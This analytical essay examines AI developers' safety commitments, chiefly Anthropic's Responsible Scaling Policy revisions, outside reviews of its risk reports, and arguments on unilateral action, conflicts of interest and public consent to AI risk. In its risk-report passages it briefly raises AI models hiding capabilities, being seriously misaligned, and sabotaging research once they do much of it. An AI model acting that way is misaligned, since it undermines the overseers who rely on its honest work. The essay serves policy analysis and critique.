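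- what it has done to warn the public and to encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, as well as from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk others already create.

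These conditions improve on the bare counterfactual argument, which anyone can make in private without showing evidence. The admission is especially valuable, because if five companies each admit to a high shared risk, a regulator knows there is something to regulate. Still, Anthropic itself decides whether marginal risk has played a major role. It also defines the argument in terms of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but some of those risks are avoidable. For example, rivals may be rushing partly because Anthropic is ahead of them.

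### When it helps to copy your rival

Making safeguards depend on what competitors do can work better than an unconditional promise, even though it sounds like an excuse. Suppose companies A and B each have a dangerous model and must either wait for safeguards or go ahead without them. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
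| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes ahead** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by going ahead than by waiting. The same is true of B, so both go ahead and score 1, when they could each have scored 3 by both waiting. If A promises to wait regardless, B can go ahead and score 4, leaving A with nothing, which is the outcome Anthropic fears. But if A promises to wait as long as B does, and to go ahead otherwise, B scores 3 by waiting and 1 by going ahead, so a sensible B will wait.

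The conditional promise fails if neither company can see what the other is doing. Both might make it sincerely, suspect each other of going ahead, and go ahead themselves. Each would score 1, and each could say it had kept its word and blame the other.

Anthropic's own conditional promises are in Appendix A of version 3.0. They use "highly capable" for a model that crosses the AI research threshold.

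- **Anthropic in the lead:** if it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors with strong safety:** if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good.
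- **A better safeguard elsewhere:** if a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic's duty to match its competitors applies only when it has strong evidence about every relevant one, so it is free to continue when it is unsure. If Anthropic is 90% sure that each of five competitors, independently, has strong safety measures, it can be only 59% sure that all five do. To be 95% sure of all five, it would need to be about 99% sure of each. Companies rarely know that much about one another, so outside inspectors would help a great deal.

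Two commitments can require a delay, but neither covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also planned for less cautious rivals before version 3.0 appeared. In the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might lower its own requirements if another developer released a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

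The last condition also prevents two companies that both follow this rule from using each other as an excuse, because each would have to be stricter than the other. Both could still lower their standards in response to a third, reckless company, until they were only slightly stricter than it was.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was looser. The company described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry because, it said, they do much less good if only one developer adopts them. It said that its own adoption might depend on what other developers did, but gave no test for deciding when they had done enough.

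The OpenAI clause applies the strict requirement by default and allows an exception when a rival is careless. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy holds the company to its most demanding safeguards only when it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful. Anthropic's policy requires more procedure, with reports and extra approvals, but OpenAI's sets a clearer minimum.

### Changes up to July 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps all three commitments, but since April the appendix has included a statement that they don't prevent the company from pausing in other circumstances. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. It called the addition a clarification, which is accurate because the company was already free to pause and the statement doesn't require it to.

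The changes to outside scrutiny were more substantial. The trust can now demand an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, whereas before Anthropic only had to consult it. The company must also disclose each redaction in a public report. But it now has to show the full report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. The early policy relied on employees to notice if the public version left out something important, and fewer of them can now compare the two versions.

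Anthropic also rewrote the AI research threshold twice. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which are very different, so in April the company specified that it meant progress. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 each year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

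In July Anthropic settled a harder case, in which AI tools double the pace of research but a slowdown in other sources of progress, such as cheaper computing, halves it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Under version 3.4, the company would not have crossed the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement and a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect that. But AI could then be doing much of the research, with the opportunities for sabotage this brings, before the threshold applies. A company could also cross the threshold later with no further gain in research productivity, if the other sources of progress recovered.

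### Risk reports and their reviewers

In its account of version 3.0, Anthropic says the new reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the main safety argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, expresses likelihoods in words rather than numbers. It has eight numbered claims, including that models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely". Two of the supporting claims are only that something is "somewhat unlikely". Readers can't multiply these together, because "very unlikely" could mean 5% or one in a million. The House of Lords committee's "remote chance" raised the same difficulty. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, even though the question is whether Claude can be trusted.

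The outside reviews are more informative. In October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. That argument weakens as models become more capable. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

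The next month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that they had crossed the AI research threshold, defined as AI progress speeding up by a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic had reported publicly that the factor was below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

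No measurement of AI progress is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so applying a rule that depends on the difference requires judgement. Anthropic also had the reviewers withhold from the public some of what they had relied on, including forecasts for future models, because it feared that the details could help competitors move faster. That fear is reasonable in a race, but withholding this information makes the most important forecasts the hardest for the public to check.

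### The threshold, and a delay nobody required

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met the AI research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that put its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the policy allows Anthropic to count expected as well as observed progress.

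Acting on a forecast is cautious because most of the evidence arrives late. Anthropic had already told investors that it might not notice a sharp acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened before. If the company had waited for proof, it would have repeated that mistake.

The declaration had much smaller consequences than a reader of the 2023 policy would expect. Under version 3.4, reaching the threshold calls for the security projects, logging and alignment tests in Anthropic's own plan, some of which it had already started, and for an outside review of any heavily redacted report. Reaching the threshold does not by itself require a pause. The Appendix A commitments could now apply, but only if Anthropic had either a clear lead or strong evidence that its competitors were careful. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

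Twenty days later, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei announced that the company had put off the model's main training by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the weights better and improve alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because that gap is so short, Anthropic's commitment for when it has a clear lead was probably not the reason for the delay, and the company seems to have used its freedom to pause.

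Amodei described other delays in the same essay. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic had held back new models from general release because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and had limited its own employees' use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. The 2023 rule would have required the same approach of holding back a model until its safeguards were ready.

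These delays count against the view that a company will never stop without a binding rule. They also did the company less harm than they might have. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. But a voluntary delay gives outsiders little evidence of whether Anthropic would wait six months while a rival pulled ahead. Anthropic chose when this delay began, and it will decide in January whether to extend it.

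### A broken promise?

People who relied on the 2023 policy have a fair complaint. Anthropic told employees, customers and legislators that it would not train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It now says it can't commit on its own to the industry standard for the most dangerous models. Anthropic kept the old rule while compliance was manageable, and replaced it before reaching the levels where compliance might have been ruinous and a promise was most needed.

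Anthropic's defence is that it always called the policy a living document. In earlier versions, it warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. It also changed the rule openly and in advance, which is much better than breaking it under pressure. This answers the charge of deceit, but it confirms that the original promise was weaker than it sounded, because it depended from the start on how rivals behaved. Version 3.0 mostly made that condition more prominent.

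The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, narrowly sided with Anthropic. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. GovAI welcomes the roadmap and the risk reports, but notes that they still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Version 3.0 would then have helped make Anthropic's competitors less careful, which would make the argument for it look stronger.

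Other critics object to more than the policy's wording. Shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, whose warning about extinction Amodei had signed in 2023, declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory. On the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against AI that improves itself, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that rivals copy some of Anthropic's good practices. But he thinks the best of those practices are still "woefully inadequate" and therefore do not justify a strategy that speeds up the race to spread them.

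This criticism identifies a weakness in the marginal-risk rule. A company can be safer than its competitors without meeting the standard Anthropic set itself in 2023, which was to be safe enough.

The company now wants governments to restore that standard for everyone. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei, in his November essay, proposes a law that would slow development by "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Under this law, a government would enforce the original if-then commitment. He prefers it to a limit on computing power because it would give a company that wants to resume work a reason to build better safeguards.

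He also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try this by itself, for 14 days.

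## One calculation, many deciders: error, self-interest and consent

Anthropic set the 14 days itself, and it also decides for itself whether marginal risk has played a major role in a launch. Several companies and governments each do the calculation for themselves and make different mistakes. Some of them would earn a great deal from one of the answers, and most of the people at risk have no say. Most of the original arguments instead assume one impartial decision-maker, with settled probabilities and values, who chooses for everybody. Jones's planner and the patient in Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with surgery are both examples.

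### The most optimistic of five

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examined what happens when several well-meaning people can each do something that affects everyone. Suppose an act would do harm and has a true value of −1, but nobody knows this. Five actors each estimate its value. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent random error, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which takes an error of more than +1. That happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five goes ahead is

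1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 58%

None of the five actors is selfish, and their estimates are right on average. The group still makes a mistake more often than not, because its most optimistic member decides for everyone. With two actors the chance of a mistake is 29%, and with ten it is 82%.

Many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the nineteenth century. It took only one, Thomas Austin, who reportedly said in 1859 that a few rabbits could do little harm. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who later left the Manhattan Project, is a less clear case. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain a chain reaction and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues, which led to the British bomb project.

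The model fits AI companies imperfectly. It assumes that the value of the act doesn't depend on who performs it, whereas founders who distrust their rivals think AI will turn out well if they build it and badly if others do. But a founder's opinion of their own trustworthiness is also an estimate subject to error, and the people with the highest opinions of themselves are the most likely to start companies. The model also assumes that errors are independent. If five companies rely on the same mistaken assumption, they behave more like one actor, and the chance of a mistake falls back towards 16%. They would then be unlikely to discover the mistake by comparing their reasoning.

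### Talking, discounting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good should become reluctant enough to offset the group's bias toward acting.

The deciders can share their evidence before anyone acts. This won't work if they don't know who the others are, or if the evidence is dangerous, as a method for building a much more capable AI might be. People also often still disagree after seeing the same facts.

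Actors can instead discount their own estimates, as sensible bidders do at an auction. An actor's choice settles the matter only if no one else is in favour, and the others' reluctance is a reason to think the actor has overestimated the value. In a version of the model where good and bad acts are equally common, a lone actor should act on any estimate above 0, each of two actors only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above about 1. To calculate this threshold, an actor has to know how many others there are and how large their errors tend to be. Bostrom and colleagues concede that real people will usually find this too hard.

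Alternatively, group members can keep their opinions and leave the decision to a law, a vote or one nominated person. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, would remove the group's bias. The table applies the same assumptions to several rules for a group of five. The last column is for a good act, with a true value of +1.

| Rule | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act goes ahead |
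|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | Over 99% |
| Anyone may act, but only on an estimate above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One member decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Majority voting does very well here. Unanimity blocks nearly every harmful act, but it also blocks most good ones, because the most pessimistic member can block any act. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. A treaty on AI that needs every major power's signature would have the same weakness.

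Scientists have collectively restrained themselves at least once. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. The biotechnology industry barely existed then, so few of the scientists were giving up profits.

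The hard part of a vote is deciding who takes part. If only the companies able to build advanced AI could vote, the vote would leave out researchers who could have joined them but stayed away because the work seemed too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues warn of this distortion in general terms and also consider giving a vote to everyone the act would affect. Deferring to national law instead would stop the most optimistic company in each country, but the most optimistic country could still go ahead.

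Bostrom and colleagues also raise a case that counts against their own principle of conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most colleagues with access to the documents presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept him quiet. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember lone rebels who were right more readily than those who did damage, and that a wider electorate might have sided with him. The case matters for AI because an employee who wants to reveal a danger is also acting alone. It seems reasonable to ask for much less conformity from that employee than from a company about to launch a system it can't recall.

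### Why the winner disappoints

A ministry with no rivals still faces a related problem, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose it compares ten AI safety programmes, each of which would actually save 100 lives. Its estimates are right on average but have a standard error of 30 lives. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 146 lives, because picking the highest estimate tends to pick the programme the ministry has overestimated most.

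The curse is worst for options with the least evidence. Suppose programmes of this sort save 100 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 30. A well-studied programme has an estimate of 125 and a standard error of 5, and a speculative one has an estimate of 190 and a standard error of 60. The standard correction moves both estimates towards 100, the noisier one much further. The well-studied programme drops to 124 and the speculative one to 118, so their order reverses.

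In Greaves and MacAskill's comparison of what $100 can buy, AI work looked best but had the weakest evidence, so its estimate needs the largest downward correction, though it might still come first. The size of the correction depends on prior beliefs about such programmes. Someone who already thinks a few are thousands of times better than the rest will discount a very high estimate less. A gap between estimates deserves suspicion when it rests mostly on guesses.

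A company that compares several safeguard designs and launches the one with the lowest estimated risk has probably underestimated that risk. Fresh tests of the chosen design, run by people who didn't choose it, would avoid this bias.

### When the calculator owns shares

These mistakes are all honest. Now suppose that each of the five actors would profit from the harmful act, and that this raises every estimate by 0.5. The chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 58% to 84%. A majority vote now approves the act 17% of the time, up from 3%, because voting reduces random errors much more than it reduces a shared bias.

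A company's interests can also differ from the public's even when its estimates are accurate. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn $5 billion from a launch with a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the world should refuse. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion and its owners' expected net gain is $4 billion.

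Anthropic tells investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, that it has to balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. American law allows this because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may put a public purpose ahead of profit. Because the duty to balance sets no weights, it is not a decision rule, and two boards could reach opposite decisions about the same launch and both claim to have complied.

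Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that experts think the company's legal form, the public benefit corporation, leaves it wide leeway. One of them, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis, illustrates the form's purpose with the 2022 sale of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Elon Musk, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. A public benefit corporation has more freedom to turn down money but isn't required to do so.

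Anthropic has protected itself well against impatient shareholders. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The public's shares generally can't change the outcome of any vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

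The founders have interests too. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but each would still have a very large holding, and the charities they support will also receive more if the share price rises. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to stop leaders from putting being first to market above everything else. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

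Anthropic's founders have long had an answer to the charge of divided loyalty. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) records their belief that safety and commercial success go hand in hand, and that only a company that leads in technology and sales can lead on safety. If that were always true, Anthropic would have no conflict to manage. The belief is also very convenient, since it makes almost any profitable decision look safe. Anthropic is more candid in its 2026 filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, quotes its admission that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than" the company's ability to put matching safety measures in place.

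Readers of the filing disagree about whether it exaggerates or understates the danger. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, it has about 94 pages of risk factors, including a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks it plays the danger down, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems with AI behaviour as routine. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it has little on the risks to people other than investors, and wants a second prospectus for the public. That would fill a gap, because a share prospectus exists to tell buyers how they might lose money, and even human extinction could not cost them more than the price of their shares.

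OpenAI made a stronger promise in its 2018 charter, which said that its main fiduciary duty was to humanity and undertook to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit. It later advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". In October 2025 it completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints every director, and the foundation's safety committee can veto safety-related decisions. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when dealing with safety and security.

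On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance, because it removes money from the calculation. But somebody has to decide which questions count as safety questions. A scholar interviewed by Fortune doubts that the directors are any more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. He thinks the board's failed attempt to remove Altman that year harmed safety, because Altman stayed and the directors who cared most about safety are gone.

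Ministries aren't impartial either, though they have no shareholders. A minister who faces an election within five years gets little credit for reducing a danger that may arrive in twenty. Voters can't see that a catastrophe was prevented, though they do notice when a factory goes to another country. A department that both regulates AI companies and seeks their investment also has a reason to hope the risk is small.

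### The taxi and the bridge

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) argues that even a company that overcame these problems and calculated the risk correctly would still lack permission to take it. Häggström imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives when the bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, but the driver at least asked. Häggström compares him with Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the eight billion people it might affect.

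Häggström accepts that a useful AI model is worth more than five minutes, and that some risks are too small to matter. He borrows the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept to get advanced AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström won't give a figure for himself, but he thinks the current risk is well into double digits in percent, far above what he would accept.

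He also warns against applying the parameter to each launch separately. If every new model from every company carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 launches. Keeping the total risk to 2% would limit each of the 35 launches to a risk of about 1 in 1,700. Somebody would have to divide the 2% among competing companies, which no single company can do.

Medicine handles risk through informed consent, which lets each patient refuse. Häggström concedes that this can't work for a technology that affects everyone, because it would give each person a veto. In the earlier table, requiring five people to agree blocks 58% of good acts, and requiring eight billion to agree would block all of them. Häggström instead asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know the subject. In his 2026 essay on Bostrom's timing paper,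 he set the minimum for consent at a solid majority of the world's population.

No institution can hold that vote. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so even an American election entirely about AI would leave out the other 96%. Häggström's standard is more useful as a measure of how far the companies are from having permission than as a procedure they could follow.

### Two replies

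Governments routinely impose risks without unanimous consent. They approve airports and chemical plants that will eventually kill somebody who never agreed to them. Private citizens also put others at risk without their consent. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker observes that anyone who drives to work may run somebody over, and anyone who stops to talk may pass on the flu. He concludes that putting others at risk can't settle the argument by itself.

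That defeats a rule against ever risking other people's lives, but Häggström doesn't hold one. They still differ on how large the risk is and who sets the limit. Drivers need a licence and usually insurance, and voters can replace a government that sets the speed limit too high. Laws now require AI developers to publish risk frameworks, but mostly let the developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

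The other reply is that waiting also kills people who haven't consented. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. If a superintelligence would prevent most of these deaths, a vote to delay imposes a heavy loss on those who will die in the meantime, so consent doesn't automatically favour caution. But a society can still launch after waiting a year, and it can't undo a launch that goes badly.

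The reply also shows why an average is a poor substitute for asking people. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to every life. Someone with 8 years left and no concern for anyone else should accept a risk of up to 71%, while a child with 70 years left should accept only 22%. Bostrom's average person, with 40 years left, should accept up to 33%. That figure is too low for the first person and too high for the child, and an expected-value calculation doesn't justify imposing it on either of them.

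### Whose values went into the research

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) applied the democratic objection to research on existential risk itself. Carla Zoe Cremer was at Bostrom's institute and Luke Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge, so they were criticising their own field. They describe its dominant approach as a blend of strong longtermism, total utilitarianism and transhumanism. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, including that of people who would not otherwise exist. Transhumanists see great value in moving beyond the present human form.

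Few people seem to hold all of these views. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broad family that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the main transhumanist association, 90% were men. Many people would call a billion years of fair and sustainable life a success even without major technological progress, but Cremer and Kemp point out that it counts as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition.

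Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view may be correct. But they worry that researchers build their own values into seemingly neutral risk assessments, which then affect people who don't share those values. They also fear that governments could use the language of emergency to justify dangerous measures. In the published version of their paper (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), they add that the approach serves the interests of elites who are contributing to the risk. They want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, and they want the public to deliberate over the policies that come out of the field.

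Officials and their advisers have already made part of that separation, largely by leaving humanity's potential out of laws and testimony. The objection applies more strongly to the choice of research topics, which a few rich donors have heavily influenced. Even there, popular control would have drawbacks. If a vote had decided what philosophers could study in 2003, AI catastrophe would probably not have made the list. The case for democracy is much stronger for decisions about acting on the research, and Cremer and Kemp call in their own summary for the field's policy recommendations to be democratised.

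### What people tell pollsters

Häggström believes that a silent majority in the West wants to slow AI development. One of the polls he cites is a YouGov survey of British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, which *Time* reported in February 2025. It found that 87% would support a law making developers prove their systems safe before release, and 60% would ban the development of AI smarter than humans. In the United States, AP-NORC found in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll the month before found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

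These results make it hard to claim that the public has quietly agreed to the companies' plans. They are much weaker evidence of how much risk people would accept. Someone can say AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs or electricity bills. Requiring proof of safety comes close to accepting no risk at all, but the question left out what people would have to give up and for how long. Häggström guesses that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He may well be right, but none of these polls included that question.

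### What institutions filter out

The best defence of existing institutions is that they don't depend on any one person's calculation being right. A proposal to spend a fifth of the budget on underground refuges would have to get past a finance ministry, a legislature and probably a court, and then survive the next election. If each stage errs independently, an argument with a hidden flaw is unlikely to pass them all. Häggström's imaginary president, who considers killing everyone in Germany to stop one person, would need many officials to obey. The voters who would reject Shulman and Thornley's extreme longtermist government can do so simply because they dislike the result, without finding the faulty premise.

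The same filter is slow, and it also removes good ideas that sound strange. One official can also stop a measure that a majority supports, as California's governor did when he vetoed SB 1047. That decision depended on one person's estimate, whether the law would have been harmful or useful.

The more serious weakness is that these checks apply mainly to governments. A government would need votes, budgets and judges' approval to halt AI development or tax its citizens heavily to pay for safety. A company might need no approval from outside its boardroom to accept a 19% risk of catastrophe, the level at which launching is often the best choice in Bostrom's simplest model. Existing institutions block extreme precautions much more reliably than extreme gambles. The law that Amodei proposed in November would also put an outside check on launches, but only in the countries that passed it.
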